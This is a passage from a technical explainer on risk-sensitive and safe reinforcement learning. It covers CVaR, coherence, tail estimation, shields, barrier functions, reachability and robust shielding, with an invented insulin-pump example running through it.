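CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / δ }.

Here t is a trial threshold, and max(C − t, 0) is the amount by which a run exceeds it. For the even policy, the expression in braces is 48 at t = 0, 28 at t = 20 and 30 at t = 30. The minimum over t is the CVaR, and the t that achieves it is the VaR. The formula helps learning algorithms because, once t is fixed, only an ordinary average is left to estimate.

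In the example, the 5% boundary falls inside a group of days with equal costs, so the calculation has to split the group. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers such cases, which are common because engineers usually work with a finite sample of runs.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". In terms of costs, the properties are:

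- **Monotonicity:** If one policy never costs more than another, its risk is no higher.
- **Translation invariance:** Adding 10 to the cost of every run adds 10 to the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity:** Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** The risk of a total is no higher than the sum of the risks of its parts.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, but VaR is not, because it is not subadditive: the VaR of a total can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose that the breakfast dose and the dinner dose each cause 100 minutes of low glucose with probability 4%, independently. At the 5% level, each dose has a VaR of 0. But at least one of them causes low glucose on 7.84% of days, so the VaR for the whole day is 100. An engineer who checked only the VaR of each dose would find no risk in either. The CVaR of each dose is 80, and the CVaR for the whole day is 103.2, which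 is below the sum of 160.

This matters in practice because a firm cannot divide a limit on VaR among its activities, as Heath, one of the paper's co-authors, explains in the talk *Coherent Measures of Risk*. With CVaR, an engineer can give each meal its own limit, and if these limits add up to 25, the CVaR for the day is at most 25.

Positive homogeneity is harder to defend in medicine. An hour of very low glucose may be far more than six times as dangerous as ten minutes. CVaR reflects this only if the engineer builds it into the cost function.

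### Why a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint

If a policy's CVaR is at most d, it also satisfies the matching chance constraint: its cost exceeds d with probability at most δ. If more than a fraction δ of runs had costs above d, then every run in the worst fraction δ would have a cost above d, and their average, the CVaR, would also exceed d.

The converse is false, so a CVaR limit, like the Cantelli bound, can reject policies that meet the chance constraint. The even policy exceeds 25 minutes on only 4% of days, but its CVaR of 28 breaks a limit of 25. But a CVaR limit also restricts severity. For example, a limit of 30 accepts the even policy and rejects the erratic one.

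Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR limit also discourages further harm on a day that has already gone badly, because any additional harm on one of the worst days raises the average over those days.

### The dilution of very rare harm

Suppose that a fault in the pump costs 1,000 and occurs on 1 day in 100,000. Its contribution to the CVaR of the worst 5% of days is at most

1,000 × 0.00001 / 0.05 = 0.2.

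The worst 5% of days contain 5,000 days in every 100,000, and only one of them has the fault. The other 4,999 dilute it. A smaller fraction gives the fault more weight:

| Fraction of runs in the CVaR | Most that the fault can add |
|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 |

CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction δ of outcomes. The engineer chooses δ, and CVaR protects against harm only at that scale. For harm rarer than δ, CVaR is the overall average cost multiplied by 1/δ. For example, if the cost is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and the probability of harm p is below δ, CVaR is exactly p/δ. Limiting CVaR to 0.02 at the 5% level is then the same as limiting the probability of harm to 1 in 1,000, so in this case the tail measure adds nothing to a limit on the average.

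When costs vary, limiting CVaR still bounds the probability of a very high cost more tightly than applying the same limit to the ordinary average. If costs are never negative and the CVaR at 5% is at most 25, the probability of a cost of 1,000 or more is at most 25 × 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 800. If instead the ordinary average is at most 25, Markov's inequality guarantees only that this probability is at most 1 in 40.

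### Protection against wrong probabilities

CVaR can also be interpreted in terms of errors in the model. If an adversary can change the probabilities of runs but cannot multiply any of them by more than 1/δ, it can raise the average cost most by multiplying the probabilities of the worst fraction δ of runs by 1/δ and reducing the rest to zero. The resulting average is the CVaR. Godbout and Durand call 1/δ the adversary's "perturbation budget".

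For the pump, a CVaR of 25 minutes at the 5% level means the true average is at most 25 minutes, as long as no possible day is more than 20 times as likely as the model assumes. This guarantee is useful when engineers doubt their estimates, but it still only limits an average.

The factor of 20 applies to a whole day, and errors at single steps can compound. If the model understates the probability of each of a day's 288 transitions by a factor of 1.01, it understates the probability of the full sequence by a factor of about 18, which is within the budget. At 1.02 per step, the factor is about 300, which exceeds the budget. The adversary also can't create events to which the model gives zero probability, so if the model leaves out a pump fault, no CVaR calculated from the model accounts for it.

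### Entropic and spectral measures

Other measures weight the tail differently. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, lists the entropic risk measure among the standard options. For costs, it is

(1/λ) ln E[e^(λC)].

A larger λ gives more weight to high costs, and the exponential can make that weight enormous. If all other days cost nothing, the measure for the fault above is 0.017 at λ = 0.001, about 20 at λ = 0.01, and 424 at λ = 0.02. An engineer would need a good reason for the λ they chose.

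*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) also discusses the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is coherent. Its adversary can raise a probability by any factor, but the total change, measured by relative entropy, cannot exceed ln(1/δ). At the 5% level, this adversary can raise the probability of the fault from 1 in 100,000 to about 31%. The EVaR is then about 314, compared with a CVaR of 0.2. EVaR avoids most of the dilution, but calculating it requires the probability of the fault, and a sample of a few thousand days would probably contain no faults.

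A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of the cost, in which worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to the worst fraction δ of outcomes and ignores the rest. An engineer could instead put half the weight on the mean cost over all days and half on the mean cost over the worst 0.1% of days.

### Learning from the worst runs

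Policy gradient methods improve a policy by making small changes to its action probabilities. To reduce CVaR, such a method simulates N runs, estimates the VaR as q̂, and follows the estimated gradient downhill. Adapted to costs, the estimate that Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give is

(1/(δN)) Σ (Cᵢ − q̂) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where the outer sum includes only runs whose cost Cᵢ is at least q̂. The update makes the actions taken in these runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run's cost exceeds q̂.

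With a batch of 100 runs and δ = 5%, only about five runs affect the update. Getting five tail runs at δ = 0.1% would require a batch of 5,000. Reducing δ to avoid dilution therefore slows learning.

The gradient can also vanish. Suppose the cost is 0 or 1 and 10% of runs cause harm. At the 5% level, q̂ is 1 and every run in the tail has a cost of 1, so the differences between the costs and q̂ are all zero and the policy does not change. With the brisk policy, the gradient also vanishes in the many batches without an episode, because every cost is 0.

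Discarding good runs causes another problem, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". A learner may discover a good strategy by chance, but the successful run is not among the worst, so the update excludes it. The paper proves that when the worst fraction β of a policy's runs all have the same return, and β is larger than δ, the probability of avoiding this problem falls exponentially as β − δ grows.

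According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), the 2022 paper proposed two remedies. The first is to start with δ near 1, which is ordinary average-cost learning, and lower it gradually. The second is to sample dangerous situations more often, but Luo and Delage point out that this requires some control over the environment's randomness, which an engineer has in a simulator but not with a patient. The 2024 paper's method mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. Luo and Delage consider it effective mainly when both kinds of policy should take the same action in most states.

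CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels up to δ. Luo and Delage replace part of the CVaR objective with this average, which leaves the goal unchanged but lets the learner use every run. In their tests, this method learned substantially better than the standard CVaR gradient.

### Recording the cost so far

Dynamic programming offers a more exact solution. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to split the problem in two:

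1. Fix a threshold t and find the policy that minimises the expected excess, E[max(C − t, 0)].
2. Repeat this for other thresholds and keep the one with the lowest value of t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/δ.

The excess depends on the total cost, so the controller adds the cost so far to its state, much as it records the remaining budget under a chance constraint. In the augmented problem, every step has zero cost except the last, where the cost is the excess. The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but it is hard to solve from experience because the only feedback comes at the end of the run.

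In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Kim, Cho and colleagues use a similar split to maximise return subject to limits on spectral risk measures. They prove that their method converges to an optimal policy when the augmented states and the actions are finite. They report that earlier methods for such limits guaranteed only a local optimum, even for CVaR.

### Plans that change midway

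A plan that minimises CVaR at the start of a run may not look best halfway through, a property known as time inconsistency. Suppose that 10% of days begin with a bad morning, with 60 minutes of low glucose, and that the other days have none. After a bad morning, the pump can use one of two settings:

- The steady setting always adds 10 minutes.
- The risky setting adds 50 minutes with probability 10% and otherwise adds none.

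Viewed from breakfast, the worst 10% of days are those with a bad morning, and CVaR averages over them. The risky setting adds 5 minutes on average, so CVaR is 65 minutes with the risky setting and 70 with the steady one. The best plan at breakfast is therefore to use the risky setting if the morning goes badly.

By noon on such a day, the bad morning is certain, so the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes are those with the extra 50 minutes. The CVaR at noon is 110 with the risky setting and 70 with the steady one. A pump that recalculated at noon would abandon its plan, which would raise the CVaR calculated at breakfast from 65 to 70.

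The augmented-state method follows the breakfast plan because it keeps t fixed all day. This is correct for the original problem, but a patient who has just had an hour of low glucose might well prefer the steady setting. An engineer has to decide whether the limit applies to the whole day's risk as judged at breakfast or to the remaining risk at each moment.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, argue that risk over several periods raises new questions, partly because information arrives along the way. They present some measures that are easy to calculate recursively. A nested CVaR works in this way:

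CVaR(c₁ + CVaR(c₂ + CVaR(c₃ + …))).

Each inner CVaR measures the risk that remains after the earlier steps. The controller can plan backwards from the last step using the ordinary state, and it never changes that plan midway. In the example, it chooses the steady setting.

Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step, becomes more pessimistic as the number of steps grows. Suppose that each of three meals causes a low with probability 10%, independently. The CVaR of the daily number of lows, at the 10% level, is 1.29. The nested version takes the worst 10% of outcomes at every meal and gives 3, although three lows occur on only 1 day in 1,000. With more steps, the nested value depends on increasingly unlikely sequences of bad luck, and it no longer describes the worst 10% of days.

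### A popular shortcut that can fail

The cost so far can take any value, which makes the augmented state space very large. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed recording a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. In their method, the adversary who changes probabilities uses part of the allowance of 1/δ at each step, and the amount left determines the risk level for the next step. The controller chooses the best action for each combination of state and risk level.

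Many later papers adopted the method, but Hau and colleagues showed that it can give a suboptimal policy however finely it divides the risk levels. Their counterexample uses returns, where higher is better, and sets δ to 50%. A run starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state always gives a return of 10. In the other, the controller can choose a certain return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%.

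If the controller takes 0, the worst half of runs return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. Let ζ be the probability that the adversary gives to the state with the gamble. Taking 0 yields 10 − 10ζ, which is at least 4 when ζ is 0.6 or less, and gambling yields at least 4 when ζ is 0.6 or more. The method in effect lets the controller see ζ before choosing, so the adversary can't push the value below 4. A real controller has to commit to a policy first. If it takes 0, the adversary sets ζ to 1, and if it gambles, the adversary sets ζ to 0.4.

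The error matters for safety because it can make a policy look less risky than it is. Godbout and Durand prove that the value the method computes for a policy is never worse than the policy's true CVaR, and can be better. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, so they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. The mistake does not affect methods that record the running total, and Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition works for VaR.

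### Estimating costs beyond the worst run seen

All these methods need information about extreme costs, which a sample may not contain. Extreme value theory tries to infer them from the shape of the tail. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, very large excesses remain possible, and if it is negative, excesses have a maximum size.

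Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built this idea into a learning algorithm called EVO. In each round of training, EVO takes the following steps:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates the expected cost.
2. It collects the costs above that average and fits ξ and σ to their excesses. Reweighted data from earlier policies enlarge this small sample.
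3. It reads a chosen quantile from the fitted curve and uses it as a safety margin.
4. It updates the policy so that the expected cost plus the margin stays below the limit, using the same kind of small update as CPO.

EVO also replays unusually costly and unusually rewarding experiences more often, so that the learner gets more use from them.

Gao and colleagues describe EVO as a "zero-constraint violation method", but the theorem behind this description shows that a new policy's expected cost is within the limit if the margin is at least as large as the possible error of an update. Single runs can still exceed the limit. Another theorem bounds the probability that they do, but its proof treats the fitted curve as exact.

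The experiments tested EVO on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot navigated around obstacles or stayed within boundaries. In the other four, it had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds, runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25. On the navigation tasks, the initial policies exceeded the cost limit, but EVO soon brought the cost below it and kept it there. On the speed tasks, EVO kept the cost within the limit throughout training. These costs are averages, so they do not show how often single runs exceeded 25.

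Gao and colleagues combined safety and performance into one score by dividing the average return by the rate of violating runs plus a small constant, then normalising the result. EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks. It scored 0.275 on a task where a simple robot had to reach a goal, well above the next best method's 0.192, but led by only 0.250 to 0.245 on a task with a four-legged robot. The exception was the swimming task, where EVO scored 0.213 and the best method 0.214. On the two tasks they timed, EVO added about half an hour to CPO's training time of eleven and a half hours.

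The main experiments fitted the tail to only 20 samples. On one task, 10 were enough to keep the cost within the limit, while another needed about 20. These results are encouraging for ordinary violations but provide little evidence about rare ones. With 20 excesses, the standard error of ξ is typically between 0.2 and 0.3, so it is hard to tell ξ = 0 from ξ = 0.5. If σ is 10, the median excess is similar for both values (6.9 and 8.3), but the level that 1 excess in 1,000 surpasses is 69 for ξ = 0 and 612 for ξ = 0.5.

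The theory also requires a high threshold, but EVO uses the average, which nearly half of all runs may exceed. Gao and colleagues found that the Pareto curve fitted their data better than a bell curve. They acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme and ordinary costs lie close together, and suggest transforming the data to separate them.

Any such method also assumes that extreme costs not yet seen follow the same pattern as the costs already seen. That may be reasonable for long episodes of low glucose that have the same causes as short ones, but not for a fault that makes the pump deliver far too much insulin, because ordinary lows contain no information about the fault.

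### How much reward does caution cost?

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the costs of single steps, pooled over all runs and times. For a fixed threshold t, this requires changing only the reward at each step, so any standard learning algorithm can then be used. But pooling discards information about which steps belong to the same run, so this method, like a limit on average cost, can fail to distinguish a few unsafe steps in every run from a few runs that are unsafe throughout.

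The researchers tested the method on four navigation tasks, with random noise added to the robot's actions, and compared it with an agent trained only for reward. The table gives averages over the last 10 runs.

| Task | Cost, reward only | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, reward only | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0.0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0.0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
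| Goal | 45.09 | 0.0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method removed all the observed cost, but it also removed 89% of the reward on the Button task. On the Push task, the reward rose. Ten runs provide little evidence about rare harm, since an agent that violates the constraint in 10% of runs would still have a 35% chance of completing all ten without a violation.

Caution can also keep an agent from finding a good safe policy. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a lower cost, but a guard occasionally appears and raises it far above the limit. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. When the guard was rare enough, an existing algorithm that limits CVaR took neither route and never reached the goal.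 They attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost and not exploring enough to correct the estimate. Their own algorithm, which explores using optimistic estimates of both reward and tail cost, learned to take the long route.

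## Can blocking dangerous actions rule harm out?

Penalties and limits on harm change the learner's objective but still let it try any dose. A shield, also called a safety filter, instead checks each dose before the pump delivers it and replaces any it classifies as dangerous. The learner then maximises average return using the doses that remain. If the shield classifies every dose correctly, even a policy that picks doses at random causes no harm, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the learner has learned.

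### When harm is already unavoidable

A shield has to account for all the effects of a dose, including later ones. In this invented example, a pump acts once an hour while the patient sleeps. Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL in the first hour and by another 20 in the second, and nothing else affects glucose. Failure means a reading under 54. The state consists of the present reading, g, and the number of units given an hour ago, a. After a dose of d units, the next reading is g − 20a − 20d.

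If a patient has a reading of 130 and received one unit in the previous hour, a dose of two units brings the reading to 70 an hour later, which does not yet count as hypoglycaemia. But those two units will lower it by another 40 over the following hour, to 30, whatever the pump does. A dose of one unit instead leads to 90 and then 70.

The shield therefore needs the viability kernel, the states from which failure is still avoidable. A computer can find it by elimination:

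1. Start with every state that is not itself a failure.
2. Remove each state from which every action could lead out of the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

Here the first pass removes every state in which g − 20a is under 54, because even a dose of zero leads to failure. That includes a reading of 70 with two units still active. The second pass removes nothing, since a dose of zero keeps the patient inside the set from every remaining state. The shield then allows a dose only if the next state is in the set, which means

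g − 20a − 40d ≥ 54.

For the patient at 130, the largest whole dose that meets this condition is one unit. Checking only the next reading would have allowed two.

### Shields built from a specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build shields from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next". One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. This limit follows from the rules, so the engineer doesn't have to work it out.

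Besides the rules, the method needs an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment might do. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment can do. The computer combines the rules and the abstraction into a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds the states from which the controller can still win. The tank's game has 602 states. The amount of computation depends on the size of the rules and the abstraction, so details that do not affect safety don't increase it.

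Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and always leaves the learner at least one action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with events so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. These guarantees hold only while the real environment stays within the abstraction, because the game used to compute the shield counts as won if the environment does anything the abstraction excludes.

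A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can correct the learner's choice when it is unsafe. In the second case, the learner may never learn to avoid dangerous actions, because it never experiences their results. Alshiekh and colleagues consider adding a penalty for each corrected action, but the final policy may still contain dangerous actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

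### Shields that permit some risk

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely, so it blocks most actions when most carry some tiny risk. Probabilistic shields instead permit a limited risk. An early example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of harm from a full model with known transition probabilities.

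One common design, the δ-shield, blocks any action whose risk exceeds a set multiple of the risk of the safest action available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this does not guarantee any overall limit on harm. In their example, adapted here to an insulin pump, there is an unavoidable 10% risk of low blood sugar at dinner and an optional 10% risk at both breakfast and lunch. The limit for the day is 20%. Taking one optional risk gives a total of 19%, but taking both gives 27.1%. A shield that allows up to twice the minimum risk approves both, because the choice at either meal is between 19% and 10%. To enforce the daily limit at lunch, the shield would need a record of what happened at breakfast.

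Even with a perfect memory, a shield cannot do everything the zero-risk version does. Suppose each day is equally likely to be a workday or a rest day, and the limit allows harm on half of all days. A reckless dose always causes harm, and a careful dose never does. A policy that gives the reckless dose only on workdays, or only on rest days, meets the limit, but one that gives it on both harms the patient every day.

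When a policy chooses a reckless dose on a workday, the shield must either allow or block it. The right choice depends on what the policy would have done on a rest day, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield allows reckless doses on both kinds of day, it fails to stop the third policy, and if it blocks them on either kind, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

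They solve this by deciding in advance where to use the allowance. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices that the learner proposed, provided that the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. In the example, if the first run is a workday, the shield can allow reckless doses on workdays but must then block them on rest days. It updates only between runs because a shield that allowed new choices mid-run could allow a reckless dose on whichever kind of day it was.

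The method requires a complete model, but in tests it was fast enough for practical use, handling at least 700 checks a second in models with up to 87,000 states. In a simulated power-management task with a 1% limit on harm, a version of the δ-shield allowed every action and left the risk at 47.9%. The new shield kept the risk to about 1% while allowing 79% of the agent's choices.

### Barrier functions

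Control engineers often work with continuous states and actions, for which listing every state is impossible. A control barrier function, h, measures how much safety margin remains. It is positive inside a safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(present state),

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. After t steps, the margin is at least (1 − α)^t times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

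In the overnight example, a suitable function is h = g − 20a − 54, which is how far above 54 glucose would stay if the pump gave no more insulin. For the patient at 130, h is 56, and each new unit lowers it by 40. With α = 1, the filter allows up to 1.4 units. With α = 0.5, h must stay at or above 28, so the filter allows up to 0.7 units. A smaller α makes the pump cut back on insulin earlier as h approaches 0.

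The engineer must know h and how each action changes it. The proof also requires that every state in the safe set have at least one action that satisfies the rule. Checking an action takes little computation. In many mechanical systems, the filter can find the permitted action closest to the proposed one by solving a small quadratic programme, often within milliseconds.

Finding h is much harder, and there is no general method for complicated systems. For the pump, the current margin, h = g − 54, is inadequate because it does not account for whether the pump can still avoid failure. With a reading of 70 and two units still active, this function equals 16, yet no dose can keep it from becoming negative an hour later.

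### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the margin instead of relying on the engineer to guess it. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from failure in state x, such as g − 54. The method calculates the smallest distance that will ever occur if the controller always acts as well as possible and the disturbance is always as bad as possible. In discrete time, this value satisfies

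V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. If V is zero or positive, the controller can avoid failure under every disturbance in the assumed set. If V is negative, the worst disturbances will cause failure.

For the overnight pump, the solution is the same function as before, V = g − 20a − 54. With a reading of 70 and two units active, V is −24, meaning the glucose will fall to 24 below 54. The filter can let the learner choose any action until V is close to zero, and then take over with the safest action.

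The method requires the equations of motion and bounds on the disturbances. Apart from numerical error, it gives the exact viability kernel. But the standard calculation stores V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion. The 2017 *General Safety Framework* uses this kind of calculation.

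Neural networks can approximate such functions without a grid, but they need examples of failure. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that using a learned safety estimate to make a policy safer can therefore make the estimate less accurate. They study a function that averages γ^N over runs, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. As a policy becomes safer, violations come later and their timing varies more. Under certain assumptions, they prove that this raises an upper bound on the estimate's relative error. A higher bound does not prove that the error grows, but in their experiments, estimates trained on fewer violations were less accurate.

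Yang and colleagues' remedy is a second policy that tries to cause violations while staying close to the first. In 14 simulated tasks, their method had the lowest average cost of the algorithms they compared. In most tasks, it also had about ten times as many violations to learn from as the same algorithm without the second policy. They intend the method for simulators, where deliberate violations do no damage.

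The learned function is also too imprecise to rule out rare harm. Because approximation error makes it positive almost everywhere, Yang and colleagues treat any value up to 0.1 as safe. With γ = 0.99, a state with a 10% chance of a violation at the next step and no later risk has a value of 0.099, so it would count as safe.

### Making an exhausted budget infinitely costly

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for safety with probability one without building a shield. Like the methods for chance constraints, theirs adds the remaining safety budget to the state. The budget z starts at d, and after each step becomes

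z_{t+1} = (z_t − l_t) / γ_l,

where l_t is the safety cost of the step and γ_l is the discount factor for safety costs. The learner minimises an ordinary task cost while z is zero or positive. Once z becomes negative, the task cost is infinite.

Under their equivalence theorem, if an optimal policy for this problem has a finite expected cost, it is also optimal among the policies that stay within budget with probability one. This is because any positive probability of an infinite cost makes the average infinite, so in this case minimising the average does rule out rare harm.

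No learning algorithm can work with infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a finite number, n. They prove that, as n grows, the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-cost problem. But for any fixed n, the policy may still take a small risk, because reward can outweigh a finite penalty. The learner incurs the penalty at every step after the budget runs out, so the total also depends on how many steps remain. With n = 200, a violation with five steps to go would bring a total penalty of about 1,000, half of what is needed to deter the brisk policy.

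In a test with a simulated double pendulum, n was 200 and the normal task cost was between 0 and 1 per step. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training. They describe several trained policies as safe with probability one because all the test runs stayed within budget. Each result came from five training runs with 100 tests each, and policies that exceeded the budget once in 1,000 runs would have a 61% chance of passing all 500 tests. In a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget.

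The method works with many existing learning algorithms and can train one policy for a range of budgets. It doesn't prevent violations during training.

### Harm as a yes-or-no signal

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, also track a budget but use it to block actions. At each step, damage either occurs or does not, and the total must never exceed a limit Δ. For each state and action, they calculate the minimal budget k, the smallest allowance with which the controller can be certain of staying within the limit:

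k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

The damage term is 1 if the step to s′ can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The controller may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k. When Δ is 0, this rule allows only actions after which the controller can avoid damage entirely.

In one example, an agent can go left, which earns a point and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If damage in each run is limited to five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit applies only to average damage, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time and causes more than five units of damage in about a third of runs.

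The formula for k depends on which transitions are possible but not on how probable they are. A learner therefore needs to observe each possible transition only once. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then

N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2S²A/δ)

samples of each state and action are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 10 actions, δ = 5% and μ = 1%, that is about 1,520 samples. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, it is about 15 million.

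The sample has to come from a simulator that can start in any state. The guarantee also requires a correct value of μ. A learner that assumes μ is 1% may never see a dangerous transition that occurs once in a million tries, and would then treat the harm as impossible.

### What if the model is wrong?

The most serious objection to shields is that they are only as reliable as their models. If the model is wrong, a shield can classify a dangerous dose as certainly safe and allow it. A shield can account for this by using the worst-case model that fits the data, as Lu and Yi's certificate does.

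In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each transition probability. They prove that if every range contains the true value, any policy that follows the shield stays within the chosen risk limit. In their experiments, they had 95% confidence that all the ranges were correct, and therefore the same confidence that the limit held.

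Their shield requires the learner to choose both an action and how to divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. The average allowance under the worst-case probabilities must not exceed the current one. In the earlier example of workdays and rest days, the learner would have to commit in advance to being reckless on one kind of day. The shield can therefore allow either safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive no such commitment.

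The experiments used three types of simulated task, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state and action. Shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often failed to meet the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met that level whenever the researchers could construct one, but with too few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet it. With more data, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield with perfect knowledge. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes per training run, averaged over three training runs, so the theorem is much better evidence than the tests.

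Rare transitions remain a problem because no amount of sampling can prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions and 95% confidence across all of them, a transition that never appears in 20,000 samples could still have a probability of about 1 in 1,900. The shield must allow for that possibility unless the engineer can rule it out on other grounds, such as a known list of possible transitions or a known minimum probability.

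Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the shield while the agent trains. They assume the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs, even though the agent had been penalized for violations. With the robust adaptive shield, the policy was never unsafe, but its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, which rewards the agent for flying close to a gravity well, the shield reduced unsafe runs from 99.2% to about 4%. The estimation method used in these tests gives no statistical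 guarantee, unlike that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. During training, the agent also ignored the shield on 5% of steps and chose at random from all actions, because a cautious shield can prevent it from collecting the data that would show that an action is safe.

### Disturbances without an upper bound

When errors can be of any size, an engineer can still choose a bound that they rarely exceed and accept a probabilistic guarantee. If errors are normally distributed, about 1 in 16,000 is more than four standard deviations from the mean. If a pump makes 288 decisions a day and its errors are independent, at least one error exceeds that bound on about 1 day in 55. With a bound of five standard deviations, this happens on about 1 day in 6,000.

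These are upper limits on the risk, since a large error does not always cause harm. But they depend heavily on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where there is little data.

### When no action is allowed

If the model is correct and the patient starts in a safe state, the elimination procedure ensures that at least one action is always available. The shield can run out of actions if the patient starts outside the safe set, or if a disturbance larger than the model allows pushes them out of it. Under some assumptions, no state is safe. If exercise could lower glucose by 10 mg/dL in any hour, with no limit on the number of hours, even a patient at 300 mg/dL with no active insulin could be under 54 after 25 hours.

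The usual solution when no action meets the limit is a fallback. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues then allows the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it. This keeps the system running but no longer enforces the limit. In a simulated aircraft task, where the shield used the fallback most of the time, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of runs, above the shield's 5% threshold.

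Where possible, a better remedy is to give the system another way to act. If the pump could sound an alarm that woke the patient, and the patient then ate enough to raise glucose by 40 mg/dL within the hour, a reading of 70 with two units of insulin still active would be safe again, though the proof would then depend on the patient hearing the alarm.

### The price of caution

Shields that avoid all risk can be very restrictive. In a drone-delivery task, Heck and colleagues found that the classical shield allowed only 20.7% of the choices made by an agent trained for reward alone. A shield that permitted a 20% risk allowed 65.6%. Safety margins also restrict choices in the overnight example. If exercise earlier in the day could lower glucose by up to 30 mg/dL during the night, the patient at 130 could no longer have even one unit.

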